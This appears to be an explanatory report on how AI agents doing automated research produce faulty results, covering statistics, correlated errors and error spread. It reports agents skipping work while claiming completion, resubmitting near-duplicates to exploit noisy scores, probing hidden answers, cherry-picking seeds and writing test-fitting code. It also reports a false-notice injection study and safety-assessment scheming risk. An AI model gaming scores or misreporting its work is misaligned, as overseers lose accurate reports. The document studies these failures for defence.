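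More capable models have shown similar behaviour. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay from an AI safety group, describes its author's experience with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. In a small project that included reproducing a paper on the "reversal curse" (the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to infer "B is A"), Opus 4.5 often skipped substantial parts of the work without noting it in its output. It tended to skip the harder parts, where a failure would have been obvious.

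When the author asked the agent directly whether it had completed all the instructions, it typically replied at once that it had not. The question is worth asking because it takes almost no effort. Reading the limitations section is a less reliable way to find skipped tasks, because the agent sometimes described a skipped task there as an ordinary limitation of the study.

The essay also reports that quality as judged by AI reviewers can have surprisingly little to do with real progress, partly because agents that cheat and overstate their work accomplish less but look better. Suppose two agents each get a task with ten parts. One completes eight and explains why the other two failed, while the other completes six but marks all ten as done. Someone who reads only the reports will probably prefer the second agent's work. If the invented group used its 60 weekly reports to pick the most promising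 results, it could systematically favour the worst ones.

This is one person's account of using agents on unusually hard tasks with long stretches of unsupervised work. Redwood Research expects far fewer such problems when a person works closely with an agent on ordinary software, but research is often closer to the hard, unsupervised work.

An agent can also report a failure openly but misread its cause. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to evaluate other models. Astra set too low a limit on how much text the models could produce, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Checking the 22% against Astra's output file would not have caught the mistake, because somebody had to ask why the answers were missing.

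### When "not significant" becomes "no effect"

A significance test checks whether a difference is larger than chance alone would usually produce. If it isn't, there may be no effect, or the experiment may have been too small to detect one. A report that concludes "the training has no effect" can lead people to abandon a good idea, because they rarely return to an idea that seems to have failed.

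Suppose an agent first tries the honesty training on a cheap test, with a separate set of 100 questions for each model. The original model gives 18 false answers and the retrained model gives 11. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is

√(0.18 × 0.82/100 + 0.11 × 0.89/100) ≈ 0.05,

or five percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the observed seven-point drop, so it runs from roughly three points worse to 17 points better. The result isn't significant. But the interval includes both a slight deterioration and the removal of nearly all false answers, so "no effect" is a poor summary of it.

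With 1,000 questions per model, the same seven-point drop would be clearly significant, with an interval of about four to ten points. If the true drop is seven points, the small test will miss it about 70% of the time.

To support a claim of no effect, the confidence interval has to exclude every effect large enough to matter. If the group cares about changes of two points or more, it would need about 2,800 questions per model to do this, even if the two models scored the same. In the farming trial, the agent's 17-point direct effect on the recommendation fell just short of significance, but with only 50 participants, this does not show that the agent had no influence.

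A good report gives the interval, which makes this error easy to spot. If a report gives only the verdict, the reader has to go back to the counts to find the error.

### Finding the faults from the paper alone

Luo and colleagues also tested how well an AI reviewer could detect the four faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it. They told the reviewer, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which fault to look for and gave it rules for recognising the fault. It judged some projects from the paper alone and others from the paper, logs and code.

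| Fault | Correct from the paper alone | Correct with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Convenient benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misused metric | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Reviewers who saw only the paper were about as accurate as guessing, which would be right half the time. Natural cases of leakage were too rare, so the researchers planted it by editing the code and altering the logs to match. This would leave little sign of it in the paper, so the poor result for leakage was close to inevitable. Planted faults may also be easier to find in code than natural ones. The comparison still makes sense, because even a much better reviewer can't find evidence that the paper doesn't contain.

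A reviewer with 74% accuracy can also flag more sound reports than faulty ones. With logs and code, the reviewer caught 78% of the faults but wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If six of the invented group's 60 reports had a particular fault, a reviewer with those rates would flag about 21 reports, and only about five of them would have it. Somebody would still have to open all 21 to find those five, though that is fewer than opening all 60.

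People outside the group that ran the agents often can't get the logs. Ding and colleagues found that 83% of the 24 research systems they examined had released code, but only 38% had released the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. Code can reveal leakage or a changed method, but it may not show how many other versions the agent tried first.

### How far newer models have improved

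Newer models are better at research tasks, although their scores measure overall quality and don't count hidden faults separately. In its October 2026 round of testing, Epoch AI, which studies AI progress, graded six models by hand on 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

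In November, Epoch published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), in which Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. None of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Epoch dropped a basic charting task from the October evaluation because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, so averages from different rounds may not be strictly comparable.

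The remaining weaknesses are mostly in judgment. In October the models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on open-ended tasks. In November, on research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. If this pattern holds, checking code line by line will gradually catch fewer errors, but reviewers will need to question design and interpretation as much as they do now.

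Another hand-graded test supports the same conclusion. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* covers freelance projects such as graphic design, architecture and data analysis. When the test came out, the best agent did at least as well as a paid professional on 2.5% of the projects. That share has since risen to 15.8%, with Claude Fable 5.

In April, Redwood Research's author estimated about a 70% chance that the problems described in the essay would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that they would virtually disappear. Those forecasts are for tasks as hard for future models as the author's tasks were for the models of the time. In a good deal of research, experts often disagree and checking the work is nearly as hard as doing it. The author thought similar problems were very likely to persist in work of that kind.

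The table lists where each fault is most likely to show.

| Fault | Evidence that exposes it | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Code and raw data | Test items, or close copies of them, among the training examples |
| Trimmed or made-up data | Code and log | The file the script loaded and the number of rows it used |
| Convenient benchmark | Report, if the reader knows the field; otherwise the log | Standard tests that are missing, and the reason for the choice |
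| Convenient metric | Raw data | Whether the conclusion survives the measure named in the request |
| Only the best attempt reported | Log, then a fresh experiment | How many versions the agent tested, and how the winner does on new questions |
| Drift from the planned method | Code, read beside the plan | Missing components, shortened training, changed settings |
| Failure reported as success | Log and raw data | Skipped steps, errors, and empty or repetitive outputs |
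| Broken baseline | Report, or raw data if it omits the score | A baseline far below its published performance |
| "Not significant" read as "no effect" | Report, if it gives the interval; otherwise raw data, then a larger experiment | Whether the interval still includes effects that would matter |

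## What new errors come from running many analyses instead of one?

The faults described so far can all occur in a single run, and someone who reads its code and logs can find most of them. Running many analyses adds two problems that remain even when every run is done properly, and checking runs one at a time, however carefully, won't reveal them. First, if a group pays attention only to the results that stand out, some of those will stand out by luck. Second, many agents that agree may all have made the same mistake.

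### Sixty tests and three false alarms

Suppose a research group tests 60 ways of making a model more honest, and none of them works. With the usual 5% threshold for significance, each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, so the group should expect 60 × 0.05 = 3 false positives. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. Each of the three reports could describe a sound experiment and give the correct number, so a reader would have to know about the other 57 tests to see the problem.

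In practice, some of the ideas will probably work. Suppose six do, and each test has 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The group should then expect 6 × 0.8 = 4.8 true positives and 54 × 0.05 = 2.7 false ones. About 36% of its positive findings would be false, although many people take passing such a test to mean a 5% chance of error. Tests with less power raise this share. The 100-question test from the previous section would detect a true seven-point drop only about 30% of the time, and with that power 60% of the positive findings would be false.

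The same thing can happen within one run if the agent tries many analyses and reports only one. Ding and colleagues call it p-hacking when an agent picks the test, metric or random seed that clears the threshold, whether or not the agent describes it that way. They add that typical research systems don't record the comparisons the agent discarded.

### The best of 200 is partly lucky

Picking the model with the best score causes a similar error, even without a significance test. Suppose agents submit 200 equally good models, each with a true rate of false answers of 11%, and the group scores each model on its own fresh set of 1,000 questions. The noise in each measured rate has a standard deviation of about one percentage point. On average, the best-scoring model will look about 2.7 standard deviations better than it is, so it will seem to give false answers a little over 8% of the time instead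 of 11%.

| Equally good submissions | Expected luck of the best one, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 60 | 2.3 |
| 200 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |

The luck grows slowly with the number of submissions, so the amount of noise usually matters more. Going from 200 submissions to 1,000 adds half a standard deviation to the luck, while using a quarter as many questions doubles the standard deviation.

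Real submissions differ in quality, so the winner is usually better than average as well as lucky. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the mix. If true quality varies with standard deviation *s* and the noise has standard deviation *e*, the share of the winner's lead over the average that is real is

*s*² / (*s*² + *e*²).

If submissions' true quality has a standard deviation of one point and the scoring noise has a standard deviation of two, only a fifth of a submission's lead over the average score is expected to be real. A submission that scores five points above the average is then probably about one point better than average.

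Hu and Tang also measured the effect by having small language models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions and solving school mathematics problems. In each round, the model wrote four versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites were real improvements. When the program scored versions on 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on questions it had never used. With 256 questions, the gap was one to five points.

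Stricter rules for accepting a change did not improve the final instructions. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, but a single estimate was still off by about six points.

Runs can also differ greatly in real quality. *ResearchGym* (2026) tested agents on machine-learning research problems. On one problem, the best of three runs scored 80.4, while the average was 30.75. Much of a gap that wide probably reflects real differences between the runs, but reporting only the 80.4 would still mislead anyone who plans to run the agent once.

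### Agents that resubmit the same work

Agents can exploit this luck too. Arcadia Impact, which does AI safety research, describes three cases in *automated alignment runs are hard to study*. In each, four to six Claude agents received a task and a score to raise. A run typically lasted about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions, each with a hypothesis and a result. The system scored every submission on a test the agents couldn't see and posted the score on a leaderboard. The agents could read one another's submissions.

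The first task was to teach a model made-up groups of associated items, such as red, dog and triangle, so that it could supply the missing items when given some of them. One agent abandoned its own work to copy a competitor. Another dismissed the practice score as uninformative and worked directly on raising the hidden one. A third decided that the hidden score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-duplicates in a row, since only its best score would count. The best score still rose steadily, and the researcher, who knew the task well, thought the run had gone well.

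The team found these episodes through "check-ins". Partway through a run, the team copies an agent's conversation and asks the copy what its goal is and whether it would behave differently without a competition. Another model then rates how well the agent's goal and behaviour match what the researcher wanted. The agent with the near-duplicates answered that it would have stopped resubmitting much earlier if there had been no competition. An agent can give a false answer, so check-ins are best used to find which parts of the log to read.

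In the second run, the agents had to plant a backdoor in a model (a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger) and make it survive further training. They reached the top of the scoring scale almost immediately, so they had nothing to gain from resubmitting. They designed harder tests of their own and eventually found a method that worked. Arcadia Impact considers this by far the most successful of the three runs, and a rerun went similarly. This is only one task, but it suggests that agents can be distracted from the research by a score they can still raise.

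In the third run, the agents had to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude had "parasitised" the AI safety community by spreading its opinions. Language models judged the post, and one agent noticed that the same content had scored both 5.75 and 3.0. The agents kept resubmitting the same text in the hope of a higher score, so the post had barely changed after about 150 submissions. The researchers asked them to try something new, changed the scoring weights and gave them a human-written draft, but each time the agents went back to resubmitting. The team suspects that fixing the conclusion in advance may have encouraged this, since it could have suggested to the agents that misrepresenting results was acceptable.

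The researcher dismissed a rerun of this task entirely, but the check-ins showed that it included some real work. One agent had restarted with an empty memory and begun collecting data from an online forum for alignment researchers. After losing first place on the leaderboard, it went back to trying to raise its score. People's impressions of these long logs were thus sometimes too favorable and sometimes too harsh. The team also warns that a researcher who asks an AI to search the logs will tend to look for what she already expects.

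Three cases are too few to show how common this is, but a larger experiment in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives a rough idea. Its AI monitor flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, and 26 of those were attempts to get a better score by rerunning the same thing. Only one of the 39 reached the top three of the leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun. The true number of methods that cheated may be higher, because the monitor may have missed some.

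### Nearly 5,000 analyses of three datasets

More test questions remove luck of this kind, but not the differences caused by the analyst's choices, which also give a researcher many results to pick from. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports 4,946 analyses using three datasets, four models and five versions of the prompt. All the agents working on a dataset had the same hypothesis and the same quantity to estimate, but they chose everything else, including how to clean the data and what to adjust for. In one dataset, they estimated how much more likely dark-skinned footballers were than light-skinned ones to get a red card. When 29 human teams analysed the football data in an earlier study, 20 found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

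The AI analysts also disagreed with one another. On a dataset about television news and political views, even the valid analyses differed on the direction of the effect.

The prompt strongly influenced the conclusion. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, with the prompt that pushed hardest for a positive result than with the most sceptical one. Merely describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made a modest difference. A researcher therefore probably does little harm by mentioning what she expects, but repeatedly asking for supporting evidence is likely to produce analyses that support her hypothesis.

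A separate AI auditor read the full record of each run, including the code and its output, and rejected about a third of them.

| What the prompt told the agent | Analyses the auditor rejected |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the expected answer | 23% |
| The hypothesis is probably false | 21% |
| The hypothesis is true | 22% |
| Search for the strongest defensible support | 53% |
| The same, more forcefully, and leave this instruction out of the report | 57% |

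The audit caught invented results, estimates of the wrong quantity, missing error ranges, searches for a favourable analysis and conclusions that went beyond the evidence. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap between prompts but did not close it. In just under 1% of analyses, the agent got the direction wrong, for example by saying the hypothesis was supported when the estimate pointed the other way. The auditor did not reliably catch these simple mistakes, so the researchers fixed them with a rule that compared the sign of the estimate with the prediction.

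With the neutral prompt, the auditor rejected 5% to 29% of runs, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also the auditor, had the lowest rate. It may have been the best analyst, but a model may also overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. All four models date from 2025, so current ones might make fewer errors, but valid analyses would still disagree. The auditor approved 3,303 runs, and someone who published only the most favourable one could pass any audit of that run alone.

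A few choices often cause most of the disagreement, which makes it easier to handle than its size suggests. In a pilot study for *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), one choice of method could account for nearly all the variation between agents. The spread stayed almost the same when the agents reviewed one another's work in writing. Bertran and colleagues also gave agents the documented method of one human team from the football study, and most of the agents' estimates were close to the team's.

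The invented group could therefore compare its 20 attempts at a single question, look for the choice that separates them, and decide which option is right. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) similarly recommends judging individual choices across runs as well as whole runs. A fixed checklist won't cover all of these choices, since about a third of 1,120 recovered items from the earlier study fell outside that study's list.

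Some disagreements are also smaller than they look. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two agents the same US health survey and asked one to find a link between higher vitamin D and less depression, and the other to find none. The first reported that an extra 10 units of vitamin D went with a depression score 0.045 points lower, a statistically significant result. The second reported no association. But in the same units, the second agent's confidence interval runs from 0.050 points lower to 0.060 points higher. This range includes the first agent's estimate, so the two estimates are compatible even though the agents' conclusions conflict.

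### Why ten agreeing agents are not ten confirmations

If ten agents reach the same answer, it is tempting to count ten confirmations. That would be right if their errors were independent. Suppose instead that each estimate has the same error variance σ² and that the errors of any two agents have correlation *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The variance of the average of *n* estimates is then

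(σ²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Independent estimates would give σ²/*n*, so the *n* agents are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces this "effective number" to a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish published in 1965. With ten agents and *r* = 0.5, it is 10/5.5, or about 1.8.

| Correlation between errors | Ten agents count as | A hundred agents count as | The most that any number can count as |
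|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The limit is 1/*r*, so at a correlation of 0.5, all the agents together can never count for more than two independent ones, however many are run. Adding one fully independent replication to the ten agents would raise the total from 1.8 to 2.8, while adding more copies could not raise it above 2.

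A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) measured correlations of 0.53 to 0.69 between the errors of three models from different developers when they judged how real-world events had turned out. At a correlation of 0.6, three models count as about 1.4 independent models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more alike between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. Most groups run copies of a single model, whose errors are probably even more alike. Agents that read one another's findings can also copy mistakes.

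Taking a majority vote doesn't remove errors that the analyses share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote didn't always select that answer.

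These correlations come from questions with known answers, and the correlation in open-ended research could be higher or lower. It could be high even when runs disagree widely. For example, twenty agents can adjust for different factors and get different results while all relying on the same mislabelled column of data.

In Arcadia Impact's reruns of the blog-post task, two separate runs with different Claude models both found that a safety-testing tool had a Claude model written into its code. Both then calculated what share of the tool's code changes Claude had made and used it as their main evidence, though nobody had suggested the idea. The second run adds little support to the first, because their agreement mostly shows that similar models choose similar evidence.

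### Adding up correlated evidence about safety

Many safety studies that agree with each other could make an AI model look much safer than it is. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, written for the UK's AI Security Institute. They consider a plan in which AI agents do much of the research needed to make the next generation of AI safe. Somebody must eventually combine the results into one estimate of the probability that the new model is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal.

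Suppose ten papers each give evidence against scheming, and each has a 30% chance of being wrong (the numbers here are invented). If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. But if all ten depend on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 10%. A combined estimate that treats the errors as independent would then be far too confident, even if each paper stated its own uncertainty correctly.

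Bowkis and colleagues identify three sources of such correlation. The agents share training data and often the same underlying model, the people who review their work share human biases, and the studies share methods and assumptions. Some of these links are obvious, such as when two papers use the same measuring technique, but others may be unknown. A group could avoid combining hundreds of studies by asking an agent to pick the few that matter most, but it would then have to trust the agent's choice.

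Human research also has correlated errors. Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with AI agents, partly because training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Later work corrects such errors in most fields, but an overconfident safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone found the mistake.

The logic is sound, but the paper doesn't measure how strong the correlations are, and how much they matter depends on the research being done.

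Two experiments with automated alignment researchers, agents that try to make other models safer, offer a partial test. In the first, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, the task was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. A score of 0 meant no improvement over the weak model, and 1 meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

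The best method also worked on new kinds of data, scoring 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, according to Anthropic figures quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026). Another method worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the top ideas on a production-scale Claude model, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise, though they suspect this was partly due to their implementation.

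The agents also found ways to cheat. Some trained models with many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score best. Some worked out hidden answers by submitting both options for a question and seeing which raised the score. On mathematics and coding, methods that exploited quirks of the data also passed a second test made of different questions. Those questions had the same quirks, so the second test did not independently confirm the results.

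Chen and colleagues guarded against several of these problems. Their agents worked on ten known failures, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. For each failure, the agents had to improve on several benchmarks at once without seeing the test questions, and another benchmark stayed hidden throughout. The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger and in nearly all simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the result did not generalise.

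The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas of 28 experienced researchers, but the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. Chen and colleagues point out that the agents' figure is biased upwards because it is the best of about 150 scores.

These results are good evidence that agents can make real progress when a reliable score exists, and that luck doesn't explain most of it. They don't refute Bowkis and colleagues, who are concerned about research that nobody can score reliably. Chen and colleagues accept this limit. Nobody in either experiment had to combine the findings into a probability that a model was safe. All the tests covered failures that people already know how to measure, so they could all miss a new kind of failure.

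### Keeping luck out of the results

The simplest remedy is to count every run. The software that starts the agents should automatically log each analysis, including abandoned ones and earlier versions an agent tried, so that researchers can report a result as, for example, the best of 20. Bertran and colleagues also want researchers to publish the whole spread of results and the exact prompts.

Once the group knows how many tests it ran, it can correct for them. The strictest common method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 60 tests, a result needs a p-value no higher than 0.05/60, or about 0.0008. This almost eliminates false positives but also discards most of the real effects.

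The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. It ranks the *p*-values (the probabilities of seeing a difference at least that large by chance) from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at or below its threshold of *k* × 0.05/60, where *k* is its rank, and accepts that result and all those ranked before it. If the four smallest values are 0.0005, 0.0012, 0.002 and 0.03, and the rest also miss their thresholds, the procedure accepts three results where Bonferroni accepts one. When the tests are independent, it keeps the expected share of false findings among the accepted results to 5% or less.

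These corrections suit analyses of 60 separate questions. When 20 analyses address one question using the same data, it is usually more useful to show all 20 estimates and explain why they differ.

Testing the winners again on new data is a better option for a group that can get it. The table shows the earlier case of six real effects among 60 ideas, with 80% power.

| Rule | Real effects accepted, out of six | False findings accepted |
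|---|---|---|
| One test at 5% | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| One test with the Bonferroni correction | 1.8 | 0.05 |
| One test at 5%, then a second on fresh data | 3.8 | 0.14 |

The second round takes only seven or eight more experiments, and it cuts the share of accepted findings that are false from 36% to about 3%. The winner's score on the fresh data is also not inflated by the luck that made it stand out.

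In science more widely, The Transmitter's *Mass-produced science is coming. What happens to scientists?* suggests giving agents public data to explore and keeping private data for confirmation. It warns that thousands of agents working on one fully open dataset would probably lead to "industrial-scale p-hacking". Private data loses its value if agents can test against it repeatedly, as they did in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. In that experiment, limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was very low, such as ten over hundreds of hours of work. As with any replication, the confirmation test is stronger if it also uses independently written code and a different design.

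A group can also use spare agents to try to refute a finding. Fa and Culjak argue that every claim from an agent's data analysis should come with a serious attempt to refute it, since agents now make such attempts very easy. For the honesty study, agents could run the missing comparison and count the refusals.

Fa and Culjak point to POPPER, a 2025 system that designs a series of tests a hypothesis could fail. It converts each result into an *e-value*, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 if there is no effect. POPPER multiplies the e-values from successive tests, and if there is no real effect, the chance that the running product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however many tests it runs. POPPER validated hypotheses as well as PhD-level bioinformaticians did, in a fraction of the time. However, it only analyses existing databases, so it can't run a new experiment that might settle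 a question.

Trying to refute a finding requires the same record-keeping as trying to discover one. An agent told to make an effect disappear can keep changing the analysis until it succeeds, as the second vitamin D agent could have done. The group should therefore choose which tests would count against a finding before the agent starts, and log every test the agent runs.

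## How does an unchecked result spread through a research group?

A wrong result does limited harm until other analyses use it as an input, which can happen within minutes when agents read shared notes. By the time somebody finds the mistake, several later results may depend on it, and some of them may look like independent support for the original result.

### One wrong file and four mentions

Suppose an agent in the invented group spends Monday finding out which of 2,000 practice questions the small model can already answer. To save time, its script cuts off each answer after 20 words. The model often needs more than 20 words to reach its answer, so the script marks 600 questions (30%) as unknown when the true number is 400. The agent saves the list for others to use and mentions the cut-off in its report.

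It then adds a line to the group's shared notes saying that the model can't answer 30% of the practice questions. The note leaves out the cut-off, a kind of detail that summaries often lose. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) cites research in which language models' summaries overgeneralised scientific claims in 26% to 73% of cases and were nearly five times as likely as human summaries to broaden a claim's scope.

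On Tuesday, a second agent reads the notes, loads the list and writes training examples in which the model answers "I don't know" to all 600 questions. A third of these examples teach the model to deny knowing things it knows. The second agent's numbers match its output files and its code does what its report describes, so this run would pass the first two levels of checking despite the mistake in the list, which the agent used without checking.

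On Wednesday, a colleague planning the next experiment tells the others that the model lacks the knowledge to answer about a third of the questions. She doesn't mention that the figure comes from one agent's first attempt. People drop inconvenient details without meaning to, even in fields they know well. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, a lecturer on children's language problems admits leaving a contradicting twin study out of talks for a year or two, despite having worked with its authors.

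On Thursday, a third agent uses Monday's list to find out which subjects the model is weakest in. It counts the unknown questions in each subject, and they again total 600. Because this agent wrote its own code to answer a different question, a reader could easily take the matching total as confirmation. The group has now stated the 30% figure four times but measured it only once. Chauhan calls the equivalent in published research "replication laundering", where one AI system's output comes back as confirmation after another system cites it. Chauhan argues that this could happen but does not measure how often it does.

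Correcting Monday's report would not repair the training examples or change what the colleague believes. Somebody would also have to find everything that used the list, which is practical only if the group has recorded each run's inputs.

Real errors spread in similar ways. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces the visible symptom in each of 95 failed runs back to its origin, a median of five recorded steps earlier. Typically, an agent forms a false belief about the task and sends it to another agent, which acts on it. In one set of runs, misread observations took more steps to surface (a median of 8.5, in ten cases) than invented facts did (a median of five, in 25 cases). In 90% of the failed runs from one system, the agents already had evidence against the error and didn't use it. Because all of these runs failed, they don't show how often agents catch errors in time.

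Some agents also have a memory that lasts from one task to the next. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) explains why the usual filters don't keep false facts out of it. If a source gives Alice's graduation year as 2012 and an agent stores 2015, the wrong year is just as relevant, novel and recent as the right one. A filter has to compare the stored fact with its source to tell them apart.

*Memory Contagion* (2026) found that only some biases in memories shaped by biased evaluators spread to later agents. Some spread even when just 20% of the memories were biased, but a bias towards authority did not spread in any of 15 runs.

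### The risk from ten unchecked inputs

Suppose a conclusion depends on ten unchecked inputs all being right, and each has a 5% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance that at least one is wrong.

If somebody checks every input and catches 80% of the errors, each input's chance of being wrong falls from 5% to 1%. The chance that at least one of ten inputs is wrong then falls to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%.

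| Inputs the conclusion needs | Risk of at least one error, unchecked | Risk after a check that catches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% |
| 50 | 92% | 39% |

A checker who looked only at the finished conclusion would have to open all ten inputs to also catch 80% of these errors, and would have to open them again for the next conclusion that used them.

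Errors in a research group are rarely independent, and the risk to a conclusion depends on how they are related. When a conclusion rests on ten unchecked inputs, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong ranges from 5%, if a shared cause spoils either all ten or none, to 50%, if no two errors ever occur together. Shared causes therefore lower the risk to a single conclusion, but they make the group's mistakes more likely to occur together.

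Suppose the group draws 20 conclusions, each from ten inputs. If every conclusion has its own inputs, about eight of the 20 will rest on an error. If all 20 use the same ten inputs, the average is still eight, but there is a 60% chance that none rests on an error and a 40% chance that all of them do.

The check can have the same fault as the analysis, for example if the same model does both. If the check catches only 40% of errors instead of 80%, the risk that at least one of ten inputs contains an undetected error is 26% rather than 10%.

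A conclusion that rests on an error can still be right, because many errors are too small to matter and some conclusions have other support. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) measured how strongly different arrangements of agents amplified errors. Across 260 configurations, that measure did not significantly predict how well the agents performed.

### A false notice in six agent systems

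In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tracked one false statement through six popular frameworks for building teams of agents. They put a plausible but outdated notice about a move to a new data source into the first agent's instructions, then counted how many agents relied on it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent came to rely on the notice, even in some teams that included a reviewer or tester.

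How far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. In two frameworks, a central agent supervises the others. When the error started with the supervisor, it reached every agent. When it started with an ordinary worker, the infection rate was 10% in one framework and 16% in the other. In the invented group, the shared notes are in a similar position to the supervisor because everyone reads them.

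Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a model much like those used for epidemics. Let β be the chance that an agent adopts the error after reading the output of one agent that has it, and δ the chance that an agent drops it in a given round. If every agent reads *k* others, an error that starts small will grow when

β × *k* > δ.

In teams where agents broadcast to one another, an error spread from one agent to another at an estimated rate (β) of 0.37, and agents dropped it at an estimated rate (δ) of 0.025. If each agent reads three others (*k* = 3), *k*β is 1.11, so the error would at first keep growing even if every agent dropped it after one round (δ = 1). Having each agent read fewer others, or check a claim before passing it on, would slow the spread.

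These results probably overstate the danger from an ordinary mistake, because agents have good reason to trust their instructions and may trust a number in a colleague's report less. The agents may also have had no easy way to find out that the notice was outdated.

When agents can judge a claim from what they already know, passing it along can improve it. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had chains of two or three models answer questions on subjects such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire, each model revising the earlier answers. In the three-model chains, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.42 to 0.27. At 55% of the handovers they traced, the next model corrected or weakened a claim, and at 7% it made the claim worse. But factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, partly because the models also removed or spoiled some correct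 statements.

New findings probably resemble the false notice more than the textbook facts, because every model was trained on text about photosynthesis but none on text about how many practice questions the invented group's model can answer.

Studies like these also need to distinguish agents that accept an error from agents that only report it. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes an AI judge that attributed errors to the agents reporting them. Xie and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding agents that explicitly rejected the false notice.

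### How cheating spreads

Agents can pick up habits as well as facts from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, each with a design and predictions fixed in advance. The agents received programming problems in which one test required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. They were instructed not to write code to fit particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. They could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or reporting the faulty test, or they could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer.

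Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, each agent could open a record of the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round, labeled "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Accepted cheats also spread among the other OpenAI models, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

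Rejecting a cheat only partly stopped cheating from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. One likely reason is that agents can still learn from rejected code how to pass the test. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%.

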